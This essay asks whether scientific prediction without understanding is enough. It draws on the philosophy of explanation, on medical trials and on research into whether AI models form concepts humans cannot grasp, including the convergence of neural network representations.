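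Events in the two weeks after the Riemann proof's release partly support Tao's forecast. Producing shorter code and draft explanations took days, which suggests that AI can greatly speed up the middle stages. None of the drafts was a finished account that experts had accepted. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

### The value of knowing that it is true

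Other mathematicians emphasise the value of the result itself. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems beginning "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". The new proof established the conclusions of all these theorems on the same day, and nobody had to understand it first.

Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is a practical example. It quickly checks whether n is prime by trying a series of small numbers against it. If n is not prime, one of them will eventually reveal that, but the guarantee that this happens early enough depends on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that, if the hypothesis is true, trying the numbers up to 2(ln n)² is enough. For a 40-digit n, that means at most about 17,000 trials. A method published in 2002 needs no unproved hypothesis,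 but it is slower. A computer-checked proof of the hypothesis would give Miller's test a full guarantee too, and a programmer using the test would need to know only that the hypothesis is true.

Such consequences were not the main reason mathematicians wanted the proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta that the vast majority of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI had proved six weeks earlier. Most mathematicians had also believed the full hypothesis for decades. If they had cared only about its truth and its uses, the November proof would have given them fairly little that was new, and they would have had no strong reason to spend the following days trying to understand how it worked.

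## Whether prediction is enough for science

Scientists sometimes have a rule that predicts well but that nobody can explain, much as mathematicians can have a proof they cannot follow. Toulmin contrasted the Babylonians, who forecast astronomical events without explaining them, with the Ionians, who looked for explanations. He thought that a science that only made forecasts would miss its main aim. Other philosophers have thought that a theory can offer little more than predictions.

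### Duhem on theories that do not explain

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *La Théorie physique* (1906) that explanation, which he defined as revealing the reality beneath appearances, is not the aim of physics. Acoustics can sometimes explain in this sense, because a person who hears a note can also see and touch the vibrating string. Physicists of Duhem's time could not do the same for light. They supposed that it was a vibration in an invisible medium, the ether, but they could show only that light behaved as if the ether existed.

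Duhem thought that questions about hidden realities belonged to metaphysics, where rival schools never agree. A follower of Aristotle might accept the explanation that a magnet works by altering the "form" of a piece of iron, which a follower of Newton would find empty. If physicists had to explain things, they would be drawn into these disputes. Duhem therefore defined a physical theory as a system of mathematical propositions, deduced from a few principles, that represents a set of experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible. Its only test is agreement with experiment. Physicists have since given up the ether but kept many of its equations, much as one would expect on Duhem's view.

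Duhem still wanted more from a theory than correct predictions. He thought it should condense many laws into a few principles that a person can remember, which he called an immense relief for human reason. He also thought it should show which phenomena belong together. Newton described the colours from a prism and the colours of a soap bubble in the same book because both are vivid. Optical theory groups the prism with the rainbow, and the soap bubble with the bright and dark bands that overlapping light waves produce. A network with a hundred million weights gives its users neither benefit, so Duhem's account lends little support to the view that prediction is enough.

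Duhem also believed that a good theory gradually becomes a "natural classification", whose groupings reflect real relations between things. *Duhem's Conception of Scientific Progress* (1992) describes this as an unwavering conviction, and Duhem admitted that physicists could not prove it. His best evidence was that theories can predict laws nobody has observed. When Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light for a French Academy of Sciences prize awarded in 1819, one of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, deduced the strange consequence that the shadow of a small round screen should have a bright spot at its centre. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

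Duhem argued that if Fresnel's theory were only a clever arrangement of known laws, it would be foolish to bet that an unknown law would fit it too. Anyone willing to make that bet must already suspect that the theory reflects something real. The same reasoning suggests that AlphaFold2 succeeded with new folds because it picked up real relations among proteins, even though nobody can identify them from its weights. But a few such successes can mislead, as they did with the Titius–Bode rule.

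### Hempel on explanation as prediction

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, took nearly the opposite approach. They kept explanation as a central aim of science, but argued that it has the same logical form as prediction. Both start from particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ, and deduce a description of an event, E:

C₁, …, Cₖ and L₁, …, Lᵣ; therefore E.

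When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. We can deduce this from the conditions, which include the glass tube, the mercury inside it and the hot water, and from the laws that glass and mercury expand when heated, that mercury expands more, and that heat passes slowly through glass. The tube expands first and makes more room for the mercury, which then warms up, expands more than the tube and rises. This deduction is an explanation if we have already seen the mercury drop, and a prediction if we make it beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, kept this deductive form for exact laws and added a second form for laws that give only probabilities.

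Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions for an explanation are easy to meet. The laws must be necessary for the deduction, testable and true. If the blood rule has no exceptions, then "everyone above 7 develops the disease within a year" and "this patient is at 8" seem to explain why the patient fell ill. Balmer's formula would explain the red line of hydrogen in the same way. Hempel and Oppenheim recognised levels of explanation, and placed laws that directly connect observable things at the lowest level. But on their account, a scientist with an exact predictive rule already has an explanation, and can only look for a deeper one.

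Many later philosophers thought this too generous. When the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a shadow 17.3 metres long. We can use the same law of optics to deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Only the first deduction explains anything, because the shadow does not make the pole 10 metres tall. An explanation can also fail to predict. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, so syphilis helps to explain a case of paresis. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor could not have predicted the case from the infection alone. An explanation seems to need information about what depends on what, but a rule can predict perfectly without that information.

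### The feeling of understanding

Hempel and Oppenheim made a stronger point when they separated theoretical understanding from a feeling of familiarity. In an example they took from the philosopher Edgar Zilsel, we hear that heavy bombing destroyed a town's morale and feel that we understand why, but we would feel the same if we heard that it made the townspeople defiant. Because the feeling would accompany either outcome, it doesn't help us decide which one to expect. A good explanation also doesn't need to feel familiar, since the law of gravitation explains why a stone falls but is less familiar than a falling stone.

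Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, attributes much of the feeling of understanding to overconfidence and hindsight. In a 1977 study by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, people answered general-knowledge questions and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only about 73 per cent of the time. In an earlier study, students estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, they tended to remember their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened. Explanations usually come after the event, when it already seems to have been likely.

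Trout adds cases from the history of medicine and science. The ancient physician Galen found it satisfying to blame melancholy on black bile, and alchemists presumably felt the same about their explanations. Darwin was also satisfied with natural selection, so the feeling sometimes accompanies the truth. The psychological studies tested people on trivia and current affairs, and did not measure how often the feeling misleads experts in their own field. But Trout's historical cases are enough to show that scientists should not accept a theory because it feels right.

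### Understanding as a skill

All of this is consistent with de Regt's view, since he also separates the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, which he treats as an ability to use a theory. Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, similarly holds that understanding a subject means grasping a connected body of information that is answerable to the facts, and being able to draw conclusions from it and act on them. Someone who memorised a table of gas pressures would know many truths but might still understand very little about gases.

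In *True Enough* (2017), Elgin argues that some of this information can even be false. Physicists often treat a gas as a collection of points that take up no space and do not attract one another. No real gas is like this, but the model makes it easy to see how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Elgin calls such models felicitous falsehoods. Her view conflicts with Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that the statements in an explanation be true, and it implies that a less accurate model can provide more understanding. The view is reasonable as long as scientists know where the falsehood stops being harmless. For instance, the model cannot explain why real gases condense into liquids, because its points would never do so.

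The physicist Mario Krenn has applied de Regt's criterion in practice. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, recall that Krenn's computer programs were designing quantum experiments that no human had managed to design, but that people typically needed weeks to work out the physics behind each one. After reading de Regt's 2017 book, Krenn and colleagues wrote a new program, Theseus, which draws each experiment as a graph and removes every unnecessary part. One of its designs entangles two-state quantum particles and signals when the attempt succeeds. The researchers immediately saw why it worked and extended it themselves to particles with more than two states.

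### Five dimensions of explanatory power

In *Dissecting Explanatory Power* (2010), the philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski distinguished five things that make an explanation good, only one of which is how easy it is to grasp. They hold that an explanation shows how an outcome would have differed if something else had been different, so a better explanation lets us answer more of these what-if questions, or answer them better.

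A car's braking distance provides an example. It is roughly

d = v²/(2μg),

where v is the car's speed, μ measures the grip between tyre and road, and g is 9.8 m/s². At 20 metres a second on a dry road, with μ = 0.7, the car needs about 29 metres to stop.

| Dimension | What it measures | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitivity | Whether the relation survives changes in other conditions | It holds for light and heavy cars |
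| Precision | How finely it separates the outcome from the alternatives | It gives 29 metres rather than 35 |
| Factual accuracy | How little it distorts the facts | It ignores the heating of the tyres |
| Integration | How well it connects with other knowledge | It follows from the physics of energy |
| Cognitive salience | How easily people can follow and use it | Doubling the speed clearly quadruples the distance |

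The dimensions can conflict. An engineer could add tyre temperature and brake wear to the account, which would make it more accurate but harder to reason with.

Of the five dimensions of explanatory power, only cognitive salience refers directly to human abilities. An account could therefore, in principle, have great explanatory power in the other four even if it were too long or too strange for anyone to follow. But an accurate network may still not explain what it predicts. A network that forecasts rain from the number of umbrellas on the street would wrongly forecast less rain if the city banned umbrellas.

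People can also mistake salience for the other dimensions. The title of Ylikoski's chapter, *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, refers to people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand things. Someone who finds an explanation easy to follow may assume that they could answer many more what-if questions than they can.

### What understanding might add

Jeannot (2026) argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that theories people can interpret help them find errors, form new hypotheses by analogy, connect disciplines and know when a theory will fail. These benefits are mostly practical, so more testing or a better opaque model might also provide them.

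The case for understanding is strongest when conditions change. Suppose an engineer has measured how far a spring stretches under loads of up to 5 kilograms and wants to know how far it will stretch under 50. Extending the line on the graph gives an answer, but an engineer who knows that metal deforms permanently beyond a certain stress will doubt it before hanging anything on the spring. Testing could reveal the same limit only if someone could create the new conditions in time. Nobody can test a climate network on the real atmosphere of a much warmer century. Researchers could train a better network on simulations of a warmer climate, but those simulations would depend on equations that people already understand.

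Understanding a theory also doesn't guarantee that scientists will know where it fails. Physicists understood Newton's theory well, but nothing in it indicated that its predictions for Mercury's orbit would be slightly wrong. Some opaque models also do well outside their training data, as AlphaFold2 did with new protein folds. But understanding can still give an engineer a reason to expect problems in a particular case, which a record of past accuracy does not provide.

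Errors are easier to find by testing. A network can predict correctly by using something irrelevant. Ratti (2026) notes in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that such shortcuts are hard to anticipate because often nobody can say in human terms what the network is using. But testing at another institution was enough to expose the shortcut in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network.

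But testing reveals a failure only if the tests include a case where it occurs. Suppose a network relies on a shortcut that works at 95 of 100 hospitals. If researchers pick ten hospitals at random, there is a 58 per cent chance that they will miss all five where it fails. A doctor who learned that the network was reading a metal marker could spot the problem without visiting any of them. People miss errors too, and mathematicians took 11 years to notice the one in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. A good checking program would have been more reliable, but natural scientists have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, which checks mathematical proofs, for checking whether a network's reasons are relevant.

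Ratti argues that scientists can still keep a good deal of control when they use machine learning. The better they can establish whether a method meets their field's standards and trace how it reached its result, the more control they have. In psychiatry, for example, researchers can give a network measurements they have chosen themselves, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, which makes its results easier to trace than if it constructs its own features from the raw scans. Humphreys worried that machine learning would push people out of science, and Ratti replies that Humphreys overlooks the parts of the work scientists still control.

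Understanding can also connect fields. Newton's laws let physicists deduce Galileo's law of falling bodies and the motion of double stars from the same principles, so a discovery about one can help with the other. But machines can evidently find connections before people understand them. Jeannot points out that large language models learn from every discipline at once, and OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis relied on connections that number theorists had missed. People can use a connection they don't yet understand by asking the machine new questions, although they cannot yet look for similar connections themselves. Connecting fields is therefore a weaker reason to insist on human understanding, at least where capable machines are available.

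Finally, people may value understanding for itself, which is why Krenn and Champion think that even the imaginary all-predicting oracle would not satisfy scientists. Neither more testing nor a better opaque model would meet this need. Scientists seem to want to be right about why things happen, not just to enjoy the feeling of understanding that Trout distrusts, because few chemists would trade places with an alchemist who was equally satisfied but completely mistaken.

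This last argument is a reason to keep looking for explanations, but not a reason to reject predictions that lack them. For example, a patient waiting for a diagnosis has little reason to care whether the diagnosis adds to anyone's understanding of nature.

### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that the demand for understandable models had held his field back. He divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the first assume a simple model of how nature produced the data and estimate its parameters. Those in the second treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts new cases well. Breiman put 98 per cent of statisticians in the first culture and thought that many of them drew confident conclusions about nature from models that predicted badly.

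One of Breiman's examples concerned 155 patients with hepatitis, 32 of whom died. Logistic regression, a standard method that gives each measurement a weight, misclassified 17.4 per cent of the patients it had not been fitted to. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, misclassified 12.3 per cent. The two models also differed in which measurements mattered most. Breiman argued that the more accurate model gave better information about the disease, even though nobody could comprehend all its trees. The difference in error amounts to about eight patients, so this example alone does not prove much.

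Breiman's better argument was that many simple models can fit the same data almost equally well. There are 142,506 ways to choose five measurements out of 30, and several of the resulting models may have nearly the same error. Each gives a clear account of which measurements matter, but these accounts may contradict one another. A researcher who stops after finding one has an account they can understand but little reason to believe it. This is a problem for anyone who prefers simple models because they seem to reveal causes.

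In a published reply, the statistician David Cox pointed out that people often want predictions about conditions unlike those in the data. For example, they may want to know how much cancer a country would prevent by reducing its medical use of X-rays. Breiman was right that a model should have to predict well before anyone draws conclusions from it. But he tested models by predicting the outcomes of patients withheld from the training data, and that test cannot settle a question like Cox's because it covers only patients like those already studied.

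Breiman's second culture has since grown much larger. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of scientific publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine-learning techniques and found at least one in 4.9 million papers. Since about 2015, deep learning has grown faster than the scientific literature in every domain. In the health and social sciences, which traditionally preferred interpretable methods, logistic and linear regression have grown more slowly than the literature.

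Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that predictive methods are displacing interpretable ones. Their figures fit that conclusion but could also have simpler explanations. Researchers may have stopped mentioning routine regressions in abstracts, and some of the new papers analyse images or text, for which regression was never much use. Logistic regression was still the most common technique over the whole period, appearing in 11 per cent of the papers.

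### Treatments that nobody could explain

Medicine is an important example of a science whose practitioners act on results they cannot explain. In a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report*, the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors are often right to do so. He gave the examples of aspirin and lithium, which doctors prescribed without knowing how they worked. He also argued that doctors should not reject an accurate diagnostic system merely because it is opaque.

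Doctors used both aspirin and lithium effectively without knowing how they worked. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but only in 1971 did John Vane show that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. He had tried it because of a mistaken theory about a poison in their urine. Researchers still disagree about how lithium works, but doctors have learned which concentrations in the blood are effective and which are dangerous.

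The later history of aspirin shows what an explanation can add. In 1950 Lawrence Craven, a doctor in California, was already recommending aspirin to prevent heart attacks because he had noticed that it made patients bleed more. He did not need to know the mechanism, but knowing it later helped researchers explain why a small daily dose is enough and design painkillers that were gentler on the stomach. One of these, rofecoxib, turned out to increase the risk of heart attacks, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. Understanding the mechanism had led researchers to a promising drug, but they still needed trials to find out whether it was safe.

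Relying on a plausible mechanism can even harm patients. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so it seemed obvious that drugs that suppressed these beats would save lives. In a trial called CAST, researchers gave 755 patients one of two such drugs and gave 743 a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on the placebo. The trial supports London's warning that theories about why a treatment should work can distract doctors from whether it works.

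But CAST also illustrates the main objection to comparing networks with aspirin. A trial of aspirin tests what happens when people take it. Researchers assign the drug at random, so any consistent difference between the groups must come from the drug, whether or not anyone can explain it. Predictors are usually tested on whether their scores match what later happens to patients. The irregular heartbeats passed that kind of test because they predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs killed people.

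This objection does not apply to every use of a predictor. London was mainly concerned with diagnosis, and researchers can run a trial of the decision to use a network. In the Swedish MASAI trial, they randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard mammogram reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by a neural network, which selected the images that needed a second reader. In the first results, published in 2023, radiologists found 244 cancers with the network and 203 without it, and the network reduced their reading by 44 per cent. Finding more cancers does not necessarily save more lives, but the trial tested an intervention, just as a trial of aspirin does. It gave doctors good evidence about using the network, but no reason to think that changing whatever the network detects would prevent cancer.

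### Machines that teach and machines that impress

Some researchers hope that AI systems will eventually do the explaining. Krenn and colleagues (2022) described three ways a system could contribute to understanding. It could act as a microscope that reveals things people cannot observe directly, or as a source of ideas that people develop. It could also be an *agent of understanding*, which grasps a new idea itself and passes it on to people. They knew of no system that had done the last.

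They proposed a test of understanding based on teaching. A student learns a scientific theory from a teacher, who may be a person or a machine, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee cannot tell their explanations apart across a range of new problems, the teacher has understood the theory. Krenn and Champion add that this method is too slow to use on a large scale. The test is also demanding because it requires a machine to pass on its understanding. A machine that understands a theory could still fail by teaching it poorly, as some excellent human scientists do.

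In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do. They may also think they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the AI tools, or think the tools reflect no particular point of view.

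Some experimental evidence supports the first of these worries. In 2016 the psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented phenomena, such as glowing rocks. People said they understood a phenomenon better if they had heard that scientists could explain it, although nobody had told them the explanation. Scientists might react in the same way to a machine that seems to understand something, but the experiment did not test scientists or machines. A laboratory could check for this illusion of understanding by asking its members to solve new problems without the machine.

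Others think a prediction can lead to new understanding even if the machine explains nothing. Champion, in *Strong Novelty Regained*, replies to philosophers who argue that machine learning cannot change scientific concepts much because people build their existing concepts into it. Researchers who train a network to forecast aftershocks must first label some places as having had one. Champion points out that these labels leave open the interesting question of how an aftershock is related to the earthquake before it. The network's success can show that something is missing from current theory. Boge is more doubtful, and thinks that where there is little theory to start from, it may take exceptional people with unusual ideas to make sense of what a network has found.

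Krenn and the physicists Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that distant collisions produce. The program found more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than those people had developed over several decades. The researchers could confirm this with software, and even by hand, because the designs obey known physics. But after studying the designs for half a year, they still could not see the general idea that made them work. They can calculate how well such a detector should perform, but do not yet understand the idea well enough to adapt it to a different instrument, as researchers did with Theseus's solution.

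## Whether AI will form concepts no human can grasp

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari may still work out the idea behind their gravitational-wave detectors, since half a year is a short time to study a new design. But some philosophers think there are ideas that no human could grasp, however long they studied them. If so, an AI system might one day use an idea that people could never understand to make predictions that they could check.

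### Rats and prime numbers

The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) writes in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that rats cannot run a prime number maze, however much training they get, because they lack the concept of a prime number. In such a maze, the junctions are numbered, and a rat finds food by turning right at the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) and left at the rest. The rat might memorise the first few turns, but it would get lost if someone extended the maze.

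Chomsky considers it a truism of biology that human understanding has limits. The genes that give us arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he sees no reason why the mind should be different. He therefore distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. Which questions are mysteries depends on the species. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments, and a differently built intelligence might find our mysteries easy.

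The philosopher Colin McGinn defined this idea in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. McGinn imagines a creature whose every idea copies something it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds worked. Such a creature might see iron rust and wonder why, but it could never find out, because it could not form the idea of an atom.

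McGinn thinks people are in the same position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. Looking inwards shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and he argues that examining the brain does not show us the link either. A full explanation would also have to tell us what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes, and McGinn thinks we cannot conceive of this because we have never experienced it. He thinks the link between brain and consciousness has an ordinary scientific explanation that humans happen to be unable to reach.

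The comparison with rats is a good reason to expect some limits, but it does not show where they are or whether anything useful to science lies beyond them. Rats also lack the tools people use to get round their own limitations. For example, few people can see at a glance whether 221 is prime, but anyone who can divide can find that it equals 13 × 17. McGinn's argument is weakest where it relies on how baffling consciousness seems. He admits that a long history of failure is not conclusive, and bafflement isn't either, since Huygens was baffled by a theory of gravity that he could state and use.

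### True theories that nobody can picture

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses being unable to find the true theory of something with being unable to make intuitive sense of that theory once it is found. McGinn concludes that people cannot find the true theory of consciousness, but his evidence is mostly that they find the subject bewildering.

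Mathematicians have correct theories of things they cannot picture. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, give the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners and n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ edges, so a square has 4 corners and 4 edges, a cube has 8 and 12, and a tesseract has 16 and 32. Anyone can check these numbers, but probably no one can visualise a tesseract as they can a cube.

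Boudry and colleagues also think it is a mistake to ask what a single, unaided brain can understand. People extend their memory with writing, their senses with instruments and their reasoning with mathematics, and they share work too large for one person. They can also combine these aids in new ways. Alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago might have concluded that creatures who had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since.

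Analogies can build on one another too. Newton compared an orbiting planet to a cannonball fired from a mountain, and physicists later compared the atom to the solar system. If human understanding has a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to become slower and more expensive without ever stopping at a definite point. They think anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should have to show that no possible combination of tools would help.

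Nobody could meet that standard without knowing about every future invention, but permanent mysteries may still exist. The historical argument is also less reassuring than it looks, because the successes of science consist entirely of ideas that people managed to grasp. And the distinction that weakens McGinn's argument makes it easier to imagine another problem, that people could have a true theory nobody can grasp. Vlerick and Boudry accept this possibility and don't see it as a threat to scientific knowledge, but it would still be a loss to anyone who wanted to understand the theory.

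### Davidson on untranslatable languages

The philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, doubted that it makes sense to imagine a set of concepts completely different from ours. He assumed that creatures with concepts have a language, and that two languages express the same concepts if people can translate one into the other. A completely alien set of concepts would therefore need a language that we could not translate at all, and we could hardly tell that it was a language. To treat noises as speech, we have to credit the speaker with detailed beliefs and intentions, and we cannot do that without translating some of what they say.

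Davidson considered a possible way round this. Suppose we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot understand Plutonian ourselves. Davidson answered that we would have only the Saturnians' word that they were translating, and that we would have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnians correctly.

He also rejected the idea that an alien set of concepts could be mostly true but untranslatable. In his view, we do not understand truth independently of translation. For example, we explain what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, which translates the sentence.

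Davidson did allow for smaller differences. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl (both are two-masted sailing boats), we can work out that the friend uses the word differently. We can do this because we agree about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat.

This concession is the argument's weak point when applied to AI. A machine could share almost all our concepts, talk to us fluently and still use a few that we could not grasp. Researchers can also test whether part of a neural network helps it predict by removing that part and seeing whether the predictions get worse, even if they cannot translate it. Davidson's main conclusion is also disputed. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) draws counterexamples from his own work and argues that he equivocated in moving from languages to concepts.

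### Deutsch on universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Davidson and claims that people can understand anything that can be explained. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that if our brains are too slow or have too little memory, we can use computers to compensate, as we have long used pencil and paper. If no such aid could remove the obstacle, Deutsch argues, then Rees is in effect saying that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

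The second half of this argument is weaker. Something could have a natural explanation that other minds can grasp and ours cannot, as McGinn believes is true of consciousness. Deutsch cannot rule this out just by calling it supernatural. Chomsky adds that an endless search for better explanations need not reach all of them. The integers, for example, are infinite but do not include ½.

The first half is also doubtful, because a person can carry out a calculation without understanding it. One participant in the discussion says a kindergartner could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing why anyone would. Deutsch could reply that people are universal *explainers* and not just universal computers. But he admits that how people came to have this ability is largely unexplained, so it is hard to be sure the ability has no limits.

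### A concept a billion bits long

Suppose the shortest possible definition of a concept is a billion bits long. An adult reads about four words a second, or roughly 25 letters and spaces. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that each letter of ordinary English carries only about one bit of information, because readers can guess many letters from the ones before. Someone reading the definition would therefore take in about 25 bits a second and would need

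1,000,000,000 ÷ 25 = 40,000,000 seconds,

or 463 days. That is about 15 months without a break, or nearly four years at eight hours a day.

The reader would also have to remember the definition. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that a person remembers about a billion bits in a lifetime, so the definition would take up as much memory as everything else the reader had ever learned. The estimate is rough, but even a much better memory would not be enough, because people can keep only a handful of items in mind at once.

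A billion bits is not much for a computer. It can store about 60 million weights at 16 bits each, which would be a small neural network today. But researchers can often compress networks with little loss, so the shortest definition of what a network has learned may be shorter than the network itself.

Fewer than one in a million strings of a billion bits can be shortened by more than 20 bits, because there are too few short descriptions to go round. But nearly all the strings that can't be shortened much are random noise, which is no use for prediction. It is much harder to show that a particular useful concept has no shorter definition. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any fixed set of axioms can prove this kind of claim only up to a certain length, and for the usual axioms of mathematics that limit is far below a billion bits.

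Knowing such a concept piece by piece may or may not amount to grasping it, depending on how the pieces fit together. Suppose it divides into 1,000 parts, each a million bits long and readable in about 11 hours, and one page is enough to summarise what each part does. Different people could then master different parts and rely on one another's summaries. Boudry and colleagues point out that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the Higgs boson's discovery, but the scientific community does. It seems fair to call this shared knowledge understanding, provided the people involved can use the summaries to answer new questions.

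Suppose instead that the effect of each part depends on all the others. There would be 499,500 pairs of parts to consider, as well as larger combinations, and a summary of one part would be of little use. People might know every part and still be unable to predict what would happen if one changed, much like Susan with her computer simulation. They would know the definition without grasping the concept. Such a concept would be opaque through size, but also opaque in principle, because there would be no shorter version to teach and no way to divide up the work of understanding it.

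### Evidence that neural networks converge

Any good predictor of the world may have to use more or less the same concepts, in which case an AI system's concepts might not be very strange. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose something close to this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text, because they all model the same reality.

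Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking which items each one represents as similar. Suppose a vision network places a photograph of a lighthouse closest to photographs of a pier, a beach and a harbour. A language model given only the captions places the lighthouse closest to the pier, the harbour and a church. The two networks have two of the three neighbours in common, so their score for the lighthouse is 0.67. The overall score is the average across all the photographs.

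The researchers compared 78 vision networks in this way. Networks that did well on a wide range of tasks represented pictures similarly, whereas weak ones varied more. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision networks, but this agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 would be perfect.

Huh and colleagues offer several reasons for the trend. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on many tasks have fewer ways to differ. Another is that a larger network can form more of the possible representations, so it is more likely to find the best one.

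The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has a related idea, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but predicting its effect on distant objects requires little more than its temperature and pressure, because the other details average out. Wentworth conjectures that most systems have short summaries like this, that many human concepts are such summaries, and that very different kinds of mind would discover them too. SciNet fits this hypothesis well because it found the pendulum's constants without being told about them, but Vafa and colleagues' transformer fits less well because it predicted orbits accurately without learning a usable concept of force.

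### What has converged

Gröger and colleagues have since re-examined the evidence for convergence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their work suggests that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as networks grow.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* also raises a philosophical difficulty called the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a network responds to horses and sometimes to cows at dusk. It may represent horses and occasionally make mistakes, or it may correctly represent "horse or cow at dusk". Measuring what the network responds to cannot settle which, so two networks could match closely even if it is unclear what either represents. The paper suggests that researchers should look at how a network uses a representation in a task.

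*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds convergence both in the overall pattern of relations and among close neighbours, but it weakens as the comparison requires closer agreement about distances. Similarly, two maps might agree about which towns are near each other but disagree about the distances in kilometres. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared video with text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to networks that predict how a scene will change after an action.

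Two networks can give every state the same nearest neighbours even if one stores variables that people easily recognise and the other does not. For example, one network might store a pendulum's angle and speed, and the other their sum and difference. Switching from the first pair to the second multiplies every distance between two states by √2, so each state keeps the same neighbours.

Even if networks' representations agree with one another, they may not agree with people's. Huh and colleagues mention earlier evidence that networks' representations resemble activity in the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) turns this into a test. If better models approach a representation that brains share, then whatever improves models should also make them more like brains. But a positive result would be hard to interpret, because most networks learn from photographs people took and text people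 wrote. They may resemble us for that reason, and a machine that learned from particle collisions might not.

### Olah's conjecture about alien abstractions

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has conjectured that networks become easier to understand as they improve, but only up to a point. As AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described the idea in 2019, very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat better ones use confused concepts because they are not capable enough to form clear ones. On this account, networks' concepts become clearer and more familiar as they approach human ability, but increasingly alien far beyond it.

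Olah also sees evidence of convergence. Freiesleben notes that Olah and colleagues have argued that networks must develop a universal set of concepts to perform certain tasks. The two ideas are compatible, since the concepts a network needs to recognise a dog may be familiar to us even if those it would need for a task beyond human ability are not. Networks' concepts could also become more like one another's and less like ours. Huh and colleagues suggest that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and if so, that representation might be too large or complicated for a human brain.

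In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. Their reasons are that people probably won't be able to reason about adversarial examples, and that machines such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold already do things people cannot.

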